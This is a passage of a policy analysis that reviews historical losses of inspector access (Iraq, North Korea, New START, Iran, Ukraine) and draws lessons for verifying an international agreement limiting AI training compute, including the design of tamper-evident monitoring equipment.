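Even during their eight years in Nyongbyon before the expulsion, inspectors could verify that the plants there stayed frozen, but not that North Korea was doing no nuclear work elsewhere. It is still unclear how far the uranium programme had advanced by 2002. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant, and by August 2026 it had built another at the same complex, with room for up to 28 groups of centrifuges, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026).

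### Iraq, 1998 to 2003: missing records and missing weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear programme. A new UN body called UNSCOM worked with the IAEA to inspect Iraq and supervise the destruction of much of the arsenal. But Iraq had hidden some of its weapons from the inspectors, and it secretly destroyed many of these in the summer of 1991, with no outside witnesses and few reliable records.

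Iraq also lied about what it had made. It did not admit to having produced biological weapons until 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. From then on, inspectors had good reason to doubt any Iraqi declaration they could not check.

The inspectors lost access in stages. In August 1998 Iraq stopped them from visiting new sites, and on 31 October it ended all co-operation with UNSCOM. It complained that the Security Council would not lift economic sanctions and that the inspectors were spying for the United States. Iraq backed down in mid-November, when American aircraft were already on their way to bomb it. A month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing his staff. He withdrew them on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return.

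Iraq had caused the crisis, but the inspectors left to avoid being bombed by two of the governments that had sent them. The accusation of spying also had some basis, since American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services.

For almost four years no UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq, apart from brief IAEA checks on declared uranium. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies acknowledged in the estimate that they lacked specific information on many important points, but they attributed this to Iraq's skill at concealment, and so treated the gaps in their evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding more.

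On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in material breach of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had to produce a complete declaration of its weapons programmes within 30 days and give inspectors immediate access to any site. False statements in the declaration, combined with a failure to co-operate, would be a further material breach. The Council warned of "serious consequences" but did not define them. The United States and Britain later argued that they already had the authority to use force, while France, Russia and China disagreed.

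Inspections resumed on 27 November under UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM and was now led by Blix. Iraq's declaration ran to about 12,000 pages but resolved few of the old questions. For example, an Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had claimed. Those bombs would have held about a thousand tonnes of chemical agent, and Iraq could not show what had become of them. Blix told the Security Council not to assume that the agent existed, but he could not rule it out.

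Iraq tried to make up for the missing records by digging up the remains of bombs it had destroyed in 1991, but the fragments could not show exactly what the bombs had contained. A state would face the same difficulty if it trained a forbidden AI model, regretted it and deleted the model without witnesses. It could later hand over the empty disks, but inspectors would not know whether it had kept a copy.

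By March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out more than 700 inspections at 411 sites. The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began to destroy them. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and Blix estimated that the main remaining tasks would take months.

Finding nothing should have reduced suspicion, though how much depended on how good the inspectors were. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst had been 90 per cent sure in November that Iraq had hidden weapons. If the inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of finding such weapons by March, their failure to do so should have lowered the analyst's confidence to 82 per cent. If they had an 80 per cent chance, it should have fallen to 64 per cent. Neither result would have cleared Iraq, but further months without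 a discovery would have lowered the probability again. The US government instead argued that Iraq was moving its weapons ahead of the inspectors, and so treated each empty building as evidence of concealment.

The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. The United States and Britain gave the threat from Iraq's weapons as their main reason for invading, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004) notes. Historians still disagree about how much other motives contributed.

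After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. Its head, Charles Duelfer, reported in October 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had given up its banned weapons in 1991. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer had expected to find more, but he called Iraq's decision to admit inspectors before the invasion a "key indicator" that it had no large stocks.

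The group also tried to explain why a government without weapons had behaved as if it were hiding them. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of its report, describes how highly Saddam valued such weapons. He thought chemical attacks had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that his arsenal had deterred American forces from going beyond Kuwait in 1991. The investigators concluded that he wanted to end sanctions first and rebuild the weapons later. They found no written plan, though his lieutenants understood that this was his aim.

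Saddam therefore needed the Security Council to believe that he had disarmed, so that it would lift the sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to go on fearing him. Uncertainty about his weapons helped keep Iran afraid, as the theory of deterrence by doubt would predict, but it ruined his case with the Council. He was also slow to understand how the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed American policy. By the time he let the inspectors back in, an invasion force was gathering and it was "far too late", according to The Independent's account of Duelfer's findings.

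Iraq had readmitted inspectors by the time the United States invaded in March 2003, although the case is often described as a warning against acting when inspectors have no access. The mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had formed during the years without inspectors, and it persisted after they returned. In the same month as the invasion, the United States held back from attacking North Korea, which had just expelled its inspectors. A government that compared the two cases might reasonably doubt that readmitting inspectors would protect it.

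### New START: inspections end, but no large breakout follows

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when missiles moved, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads.

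In 2020 both governments agreed to pause the inspections because of the pandemic. They kept exchanging data and notifications, and neither accused the other of using the pause to cheat. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years.

Talks about resuming inspections then failed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia declared its bases temporarily exempt from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States, which the US government denied. The United States was missing the same information as in the previous two years without inspections, but the reason was now more suspicious because Russia was refusing visits that the United States wanted to make.

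On 21 February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. It also stopped the data exchanges but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. For Russia to return, President Putin required the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Neither condition concerned how the inspections worked, so no change in procedure could have satisfied Russia.

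The US government called the suspension "legally invalid" and announced countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The United States withheld its own data, stopped most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It described these steps as reversible and continued to observe the limits. The countermeasures gave Russia a reason to resume co-operation, but they also reduced what Russia could learn about American forces in the meantime. Both countries still notified each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

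Satellite images can show how many silos, submarines and bombers a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. This uncertainty mattered because Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, reported 1,549 deployed warheads, just one fewer than the limit. A verifier of an AI agreement that lost its inspectors would have a similar problem, because it could still see the data centres but not what the chips were computing.

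The U.S. State Department (2025) could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024. Its analysts thought Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of that year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. However, in its reports after the suspension, the department found no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

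Those reports distinguished what the United States knew from what it suspected. Russia had certainly committed a procedural breach and might have committed a small substantive violation, but there was no sign of a breakout. Mast (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, judged Russia more harshly, writing in January 2026 that it had violated the treaty repeatedly and blatantly. That fairly describes the refused inspections, but it does not imply that Russia had deployed many more warheads.

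The American response to New START's suspension was restrained partly because the stakes were limited. A few dozen extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with more than 1,400 deployed warheads each. If Russia had added hundreds, the United States could have added as many from storage. A state might gain far more from a hidden lead in AI, and its rivals might have no equivalent reserve, so that restraint may be hard to repeat.

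In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did too. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* reports that President Trump called that day for a new and better treaty instead of an extension.

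It was unclear what the US and Russian governments had agreed. Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). On 16 February Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said he knew of no such agreement, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia* (2026).

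Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, and the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Their statement did not restore any limits or inspections.

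Both countries can deploy more long-range warheads, but it is unclear whether either has done so since February, because neither now has to declare them to the other. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned shortly before it expired that Russia might load warheads faster than the United States if the Americans began to expand their force. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that a 2026 State Department report found no sign yet of a large Russian increase in shorter-range weapons, which the treaty never covered.

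### Ukraine's unanswered question

Exchanges of information can fail even when no site is closed. Under the Vienna Document, a set of rules on military openness in Europe, a government can ask another to explain unusual troop movements, and the other should answer within 48 hours. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia about the forces near Ukraine's border. Two days later, Ukraine's foreign minister announced that Russia had not answered. Russia denied planning an attack but invaded on 24 February.

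Russia's failure to answer was a weaker warning than it looks, because Russia had behaved in much the same way the year before. In April 2021 Ukraine used the same procedure during an earlier build-up, and Russia stayed away from the meeting that followed. It then announced a partial withdrawal and did not invade for another ten months. By February 2022 the United States was predicting an attack from its own intelligence, so Russia's silence gave it little new information.

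### Why five cases do not give an error rate

The table treats the two North Korean refusals separately and includes the Vienna Document query.

| Case | What was lost | Reason offered | How others read it | What they did | What later proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Access to two suspected waste sites | Military secrecy | Probably hiding plutonium | Appealed to it to comply, then negotiated | North Korea built a bomb, but nobody knows how much plutonium it hid in 1993 |
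| North Korea, 2002 | All seals, cameras and inspectors | Need for electricity | A bomb programme or a bargaining move | Expressed concern, then negotiated | It tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iraq, 1998 | Almost all inspections for four years | Spying and continued sanctions | Hidden weapons | Bombed it in 1998 and invaded in 2003 | It had no stockpiles |
| New START, 2022–23 | Inspections, data and most notifications | Travel restrictions, then the war in Ukraine | A breach of the inspection rules | Withheld matching information | No large-scale excess found, perhaps a small one |
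| Vienna Document, 2022 | An answer about troop movements | Denied any plan to attack | Possible preparation for war | Warned of an invasion and threatened sanctions | Russia invaded |

Three of the five cases (60 per cent) involved a real danger, but five cases are too few to reliably estimate how often a loss of access signals one. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent.

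The best-known cases of states shutting inspectors out are far from a random sample. People remember them because they led to a bomb, a war or the end of a treaty. Historians don't write about a camera that fails in a country nobody suspects and that a technician replaces the next week. A list of famous cases therefore leaves out most harmless interruptions, and it may also leave out undetected cheating.

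The count also depends on definitions. Iraq was a false alarm about stockpiles, but Saddam did hope to rebuild them. New START was a false alarm about whether Russia broke out, but possibly not about whether it ever exceeded 1,550 warheads. Counting the 2020 pandemic pause as a loss of access would add one more harmless case. The cases also influenced one another, since the war in Iraq was one reason the Security Council did so little about North Korea.

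The verifier of an AI agreement could collect better evidence from the first day by recording every interruption, including routine ones, along with the host's explanation and any cause investigators later found. After a few years, it would have a rough estimate of how often access fails in compliant states in peacetime. It would still know much less about how often access fails during a breakout, because it would probably have seen very few breakouts, or none.

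## When war cuts the monitoring

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 just before the bombing started. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites that IAEA inspectors were there to monitor, and Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since. Under an AI agreement, an attack could likewise destroy part of the monitoring and lead the host to withhold the rest. Outsiders could not then tell whether the host was trying to protect its sites from further attack or evade inspection.

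### Cameras removed before the war

Iran began to reduce access four years earlier. A 2015 deal with six major powers had given the Agency extra monitoring, including cameras in the workshops that made centrifuges. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped most of the extra inspections. It left the cameras running but kept the recordings, which it promised to hand over if the sanctions ended.

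That June, saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, destroying one of the Agency's four cameras and damaging another. Iran then removed all four and said it was investigating whether the attackers had used them, an idea the Agency rejected. Iran allowed replacements six months later. In June 2022, after the Agency's Board criticised Iran over undeclared nuclear material, Iran removed 27 cameras.

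According to the IAEA's report of June 2026, inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot say how many centrifuges the country has. This gap predates the war, but it makes the later gaps more worrying, because a state with a hidden stock of centrifuges could do far more with missing uranium.

### June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an inspection. The inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning, and the Agency cancelled the visit and stopped all its checks in Iran. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. By the end of the month the Agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

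Iran had not ordered this halt, but soon adopted it as policy. Parliament voted on 25 June to suspend co-operation with the Agency (UN News, 2025), and the president signed the law on 2 July. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks as its reasons.

Until then, the Agency had known a great deal about Iran's uranium. It estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, and its inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of that. Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90 per cent, a short technical step from 60. The Agency counts 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains that much, so the stock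 would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, has given the same figure and added that it does not mean Iran has a bomb, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

### How late the check is

The Agency sets "timeliness goals" for how often inspectors should check each kind of nuclear material. It bases them on how long a state would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb. The goal is one year for low-enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in spent reactor fuel and one month for highly enriched uranium.

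A missed goal means that a state could have diverted the material before inspectors could notice, but it is not evidence that the state did so. According to the IAEA's February 2026 report, the agency told Iran at the end of July 2025 that the check of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue. By mid-November 2026, the gap in checks had reached 17 months.

A timeliness goal for AI would have to be much shorter. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in 2.3 days. The amount of computation a state could have done also grows the longer its chips go unmonitored, whereas a stockpile of 440 kilograms of uranium stays the same size. In 17 months, the same chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, more than 200 times the limit.

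### The Cairo arrangement and the sites that stayed open

On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections. It covered every declared site. Grossi said it also provided for reports on the bombed sites and the nuclear material there, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. The Agency could have started with Iran's written account and worked out with Iran how to check it.

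Iran called the arrangement void after UN sanctions returned later that month. By 12 November, Iran had done nothing to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November, the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran formally terminated the arrangement the same day.

Even so, inspectors kept returning to undamaged sites. Of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Agency judged that 13 had escaped the attacks. Inspectors went back to the Bushehr power station in late August, and in October and November they made ten inspections at seven facilities. By mid-February 2026 they had visited all 13 except a power station in early construction that contained no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the other nine.

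Satellite images that month showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The Agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied the same day that normal inspections were untenable in the circumstances.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. Two days later, it was still trying to reach Iran's nuclear regulator and had received no answer (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, in early June and mid-September.

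A preliminary deal between the United States and Iran in June briefly offered a chance to restore inspections. Grossi said the deal required access for his inspectors, but Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Iran says the United States broke the preliminary deal about three weeks later by resuming its attacks. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September.

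In November 2026 the Agency still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the bombed tunnel network. The Agency has offered to start by examining the plant's design documents in Tehran, but that has not happened.

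### Two readings of the gap

The Agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". It calls the unchecked uranium a "matter of proliferation concern", though it does not accuse Iran of diverting any. Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and offered to take Iran's security concerns into account. But he told Iran in February that it could not make co-operation conditional on an end to the threats it perceived.

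Western governments have argued much the same. Speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, Farrey (2026) conceded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that safety concerns had affected inspections, but pointed out that the Agency saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that in November the same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

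Iran argues that its attackers caused the gap. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), its ambassador to the Agency, called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible" and noted that the Agency had been the first to stop inspections, for the same reason. He said Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them, and pointed out that the Agency had never reported the diversion of any Iranian nuclear material. In November, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), he argued that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect.

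Russia supported Iran. In November 2025, its delegation to the IAEA said in the *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025) that nothing in the Agency's latest report called for emergency action.

Neither side's argument fully answers the other's. The Western statement is about the condition of the buildings, while Iran is also worried about new attacks. It had good reason to be, because the second war began two days after a round of talks with the United States that Grossi had attended. But the Agency's decision to withdraw in June 2025 doesn't explain why Iran kept the bombed sites closed after the inspectors asked to return, or the lack of a written report.

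Iran may also be withholding access to gain leverage in negotiations. In September 2026 its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). If an agreement would make inspections possible, collapsed tunnels cannot be the only obstacle. But an agreement might also end the attacks, so the offer is consistent with Iran's stated reason too.

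### What the pattern of access adds

Iran opened the sites where it had little to hide and closed those where the uranium had been. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) emphasised that there had been no inspections at the key sites for proliferation. Israel and the United States had bombed those sites because they mattered most to the nuclear programme, so a government would have closed much the same places whether it was hiding uranium, afraid of another raid or holding out for a better deal. The pattern therefore looks incriminating whichever of these motives Iran had.

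Sites that were bombed but harmless, or sensitive but undamaged, are more informative, and Iran has a few of each. Iran kept inspectors out of the unfinished reactor at Khondab, which was damaged in the attacks but had never contained nuclear material. It let them into the Tehran Research Reactor, which was undamaged but uses fuel enriched to 20 per cent, a level the Agency classes as highly enriched. Until February 2026, Iran's decisions seem to have depended more on whether a site had been attacked than on how sensitive it was. This slightly favours Iran's explanation, although a government with something to hide might also use a general rule about damaged sites as cover.

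Bushehr counts against that explanation. Iran reported attacks on the site to the Agency four times in March and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors were working there on 1 June, so recent attacks do not make an inspection impossible. However, an inspection at Bushehr reveals few secrets, because the reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5 per cent.

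Iran's failure to report is more suspicious than its refusal to let inspectors in. Its safeguards agreement requires it to report without delay on the bombed facilities and their nuclear material, which it could do without sending anyone into a collapsed tunnel. But an honest report might list where the uranium is now, and Iran may fear that its enemies would read it. The Associated Press reports that Iran complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the Agency must keep its information confidential.

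Invented figures can illustrate why a missing written report might be stronger evidence than closed sites. If an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability that Iran has diverted uranium towards a bomb, the closed sites might change that estimate very little. A state that had diverted uranium would almost certainly keep the bombed sites closed, say 95 times in 100, but a frightened state that had diverted none might do so 80 times in 100. The closed sites would then raise the probability only to about 23 per cent. If the diverting state would also withhold the report 95 times in 100, but the frightened state only 50 times, the missing report would raise the probability further, to about 36 per cent. An analyst who thinks that nearly any government would refuse to tell its attackers where its uranium is should stay close to 23 per cent.

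The verifier of an AI agreement could use the same approach after an attack. It could ask to see a damaged data centre that held only a bank's records, or request a list of surviving chips without their locations. A host that refused even these requests would find it harder to blame its refusal on the danger of another attack.

The Agency cannot say whether Iran's uranium is buried under rubble, in the tunnels where Iran had stored it, or somewhere else. Satellite images show activity at several bombed sites, including enrichment plants, but the Agency cannot tell what it is for. The traffic at the Isfahan tunnels in February could have been for salvaging equipment, protecting the tunnels from another raid, or removing uranium. The attacks badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors unable to locate uranium they had previously measured almost to the kilogram.

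### Ukraine, 2022: silence without suspicion

The Agency lost monitoring data from two Ukrainian nuclear sites in March 2022 but did not treat Ukraine as a suspect. Russian troops had seized the closed Chornobyl plant on 24 February, the first day of the invasion, and the Zaporizhzhia power station on 4 March. The Agency announced on 8 March that its monitoring systems at Chornobyl had stopped sending data to Vienna, and the next day that it had also lost the data from Zaporizhzhia. Both sites held large amounts of nuclear fuel.

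The Agency said publicly that it was concerned, that it did not yet know the cause, and that it was still receiving data from Ukraine's other nuclear power stations. The link to Zaporizhzhia was working again within days, though it failed twice more that summer, once for almost two weeks. Restoring data from Chornobyl took longer. Russian troops left at the end of March, Grossi brought a team and equipment to the site in late April, and data was flowing normally again by June.

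When the Zaporizhzhia link came back, the Agency checked its camera recordings from the interruption for gaps. The broken connection had delayed the evidence but not destroyed it. In its later reports on Ukraine, the Agency said it had found no indication that would give rise to a proliferation concern, which is almost the opposite of its wording about Iran.

The Agency had several reasons to treat the two countries differently. Ukraine had not cut the links and wanted them back. It reported what it knew and helped with repairs where it controlled the territory. The Russian army controlled the sites that had stopped sending data, and Russia already has thousands of nuclear weapons and doesn't need to steal Ukrainian fuel to make more. Most of the material was in spent fuel, which is dangerously radioactive, and extracting the plutonium from it requires a large chemical plant. Iran, by contrast,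 had a long record of unanswered questions and uranium close to weapons grade.

Ukraine also invited inspectors after Russia claimed in October 2022 that it was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The inspectors visited three sites within about two weeks and found no sign of one. By September 2024, the IAEA had been keeping its own staff at Ukraine's nuclear power stations for two years (IAEA, 2024).

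The comparison with AI is imperfect because Russia had little use for Ukraine's spent fuel, whereas an invading army might badly want a data centre full of AI chips. If one member of an AI agreement occupied part of another, the verifier would have to suspect the occupier of using the captured chips. A rule that held the original owner responsible for every chip that stopped reporting on its territory would wrongly put the blame on the invaded country.

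### What war does to data centres and cables

AI monitoring would depend on buildings, power lines and communications, which wars and governments already disrupt. The table lists some of the best-documented interruptions of 2025 and early 2026, including a few peacetime accidents for comparison.

| What failed | Cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Data cable between Latvia and Sweden, January 2025 | A ship's anchor | About a month until repair |
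| Iran's internet, June 2025 | Government order during the war | Several days |
| Cables in the Red Sea, September 2025 | Probably a ship's anchor | Slower traffic at first, with repairs taking weeks |
| South Korean government data centre, September 2025 | A battery fire | Weeks for many services; some files lost for good |
| Afghanistan's internet, September 2025 | Taliban order | About two days |
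| Iran's internet, January 2026 | Government order during protests | About three weeks |
| Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026 | Drone strikes during the war | Amazon expected a prolonged recovery |

When the second war began, Iran's government again shut off most of the country's internet, this time for weeks. Drones struck two Amazon buildings in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Neither country had started the war, so an AI verifier could lose sensors even in states that were not trying to fight.

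Attacks on the electricity supply have similar effects. On 1 October 2025, a strike on a substation blacked out the protective structure over Chornobyl's destroyed reactor for three hours, according to *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (Kitsell, 2025). The IAEA (2026) reported that in May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed its diesel generators. A large data centre has generators too, but its operator would probably use them to keep services running for its most important customers before resuming a training run.

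A severed cable is less worrying for a verifier than it looks, because traffic usually takes another route and a monitoring device that sends only short reports could use a satellite link. Finding the cause may take time, though. After the cable between Latvia and Sweden broke, Swedish prosecutors boarded a suspect ship and needed eight days to rule out sabotage. In that time, 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit three times over.

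A national internet shutdown is the hardest case because it stops the sensors from reporting but leaves the chips working. Engineers can train a model on machines inside one building without an outside connection. In a two-day shutdown like Afghanistan's, 10,000 H100s would fall slightly short of 10^24 operations. In a 20-day shutdown, about as long as Iran's in January 2026, they could perform nearly nine times that number.

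Governments also shut down networks deliberately, to stop protesters from organising or because they fear that enemies are using the network to guide drones and run spies. Evidence that an official cut the connection on purpose would therefore not show that the state was breaking the AI agreement. The verifier would need to know whether the government had cut off everybody or only the monitoring devices, and whether it was willing to give those devices another route.

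Records can be lost without anyone intending it. The South Korean fire destroyed about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup, and a fire at a data centre could destroy its chip logs in the same way.

### Reasons to hide computing from an enemy

In a war, an armed force may use AI chips to analyse satellite images, plan supply routes, guide drones or defend networks. An enemy would have good reason to bomb them, and an AI agreement's register of large clusters would help it choose targets. Power readings could also help the enemy, because a sudden rise might reveal that an operation was about to start, and a fall after an air raid would confirm that the bombs had worked.

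A defender might therefore switch off sensors, divide a large cluster among several bunkers, or move the chips into ordinary office buildings. A government preparing a breakout might do the same. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice to move them, while a council that may include the attacker considers the request. A government is unlikely to leave its most valuable machines under bombardment for that long.

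Ukraine took an open version of this precaution. A week before the invasion, its parliament allowed the government to store data abroad, and officials then copied tax, property and other records to foreign cloud companies. Moving computing to a neutral country protects it from missiles and could leave the chips there open to inspection. But few governments would send their most secret military computing abroad, and a great power might not trust any other country to host it.

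Past leaks, real or suspected, make concealment more likely. Iran's suspicion of the cameras at Karaj and its complaint about the American reward both arose from the fear that monitoring would help an attacker. This fear can affect a government's decisions even without proof that an inspection agency passed on secrets. Members of an AI agreement would have even more reason to fear this if their most likely enemy supplied some of the inspectors, as the United States and China would for each other under the draft.

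These reasons better explain why a state would refuse to reveal where its chips are than why it would refuse to limit their use. It could keep the locations secret and still promise not to train any model above the limit, but other governments would have no way to check. If the war is going badly, the state may also want the forbidden capability as a weapon, so the same attack can give it both an innocent reason to hide its chips and a new reason to cheat.

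### Treaties in wartime

War does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, either between the states at war or between one of them and a neutral state, according to draft articles published in 2011 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not binding, but they are the fullest statement of the rules. If a treaty has its own rules for wartime, those apply. If not, lawyers look at its subject, its purpose, the number of parties and the scale of the war.

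The Commission listed kinds of treaty that normally continue during war because of their subject, such as those on human rights, the environment and the conduct of war. The list does not include arms control or AI. A state that wants to suspend a treaty because of a war should notify the other parties, who may object.

A state acting in self-defence may suspend a treaty to the extent that it is incompatible with that defence. An aggressor may not suspend a treaty if it would benefit from doing so. But both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves, so both would claim the right to stop monitoring.

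Najafi also relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 lets a state end a treaty when something indispensable for carrying it out has disappeared or been destroyed, but only suspend it if the obstacle is temporary. Article 62 covers an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances that radically transforms a state's remaining duties. Courts apply both narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments when Hungary tried to use them to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams in the Danube.

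Article 61 might excuse Iran from showing inspectors a hall that no longer exists, but it is a much weaker excuse for failing to report where the uranium is. Article 62 is difficult to invoke because paragraph 76(d) of the model safeguards agreement covers unusual circumstances, so the drafters evidently foresaw emergencies of some kind. Self-defence seems to be Iran's better argument, since Iran could say that a report on the uranium would expose the country to another attack. Iran came close to making this argument in its February 2026 letter to the Agency, which cited "essential security considerations". Even then, Iran would have to show why it could not share any of the information with the Agency in confidence.

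The general law of treaties allows suspension in some cases, but the Agency claims that no circumstances can justify it. The Agency relies on the safeguards agreement itself, which remains in force as long as Iran belongs to the NPT and does not allow Iran to suspend it on its own.

Because a treaty's own wartime rules take priority, the negotiators of an AI agreement could settle much of this argument in advance. They might let a state under attack keep the locations of its chips secret for a fixed number of days, if it still reported how many it had and let inspectors into any data centre it did not claim to be using for defence. They would also have to decide who judges whether a state is under attack, and whether the member that attacked it may vote.

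## Monitoring equipment that can tell a deliberate cut from a fault

After an attack, technicians may be unable to reach a data centre that has stopped reporting for weeks, and a host government that fears another raid may not want them there. Other governments then have to rely on what the monitoring equipment sent before the interruption and what it sends afterwards. If a sensor simply stops, they learn almost nothing. Engineers can design the equipment so that a broken cable, an opened casing and a planned repair each leave a different trace.

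The table lists six features that help and the error each one reduces.

| Feature | Error it reduces | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed status messages every few minutes | Missed breakouts, because the verifier notices a gap at once | Why the messages stopped |
| Separate signals for "fault", "tampering" and "no contact" | Both, because a failed power supply no longer looks like an opened casing | Who tampered with the device, or what cut the contact |
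| Independent routes for the data | False alarms caused by one broken cable | The cause, if every route fails |
| Local storage that fills the gap once contact returns | Mainly false alarms | Anything, if the device is destroyed |
| Notice of planned outages | False alarms during maintenance | Whether maintenance is the real purpose |
| A third party able to visit | Both | What happened before the visitor arrived |

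A device signs a message using a secret number called a private key. The verifier uses a matching public key to check that the message came from that device and that nobody has altered it. If each message also carries the time and a serial number, nobody can pass off an old message as new. The scheme depends on keeping the private key secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because anyone who obtained a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

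Frequent messages require few resources. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s need about 33 minutes to perform 10^22 operations, the size at which the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues starts requiring approval. With a message every five minutes, the verifier would notice a gap well before that, but would still have to find out what caused it.

### 1961: separate lines through one relay station

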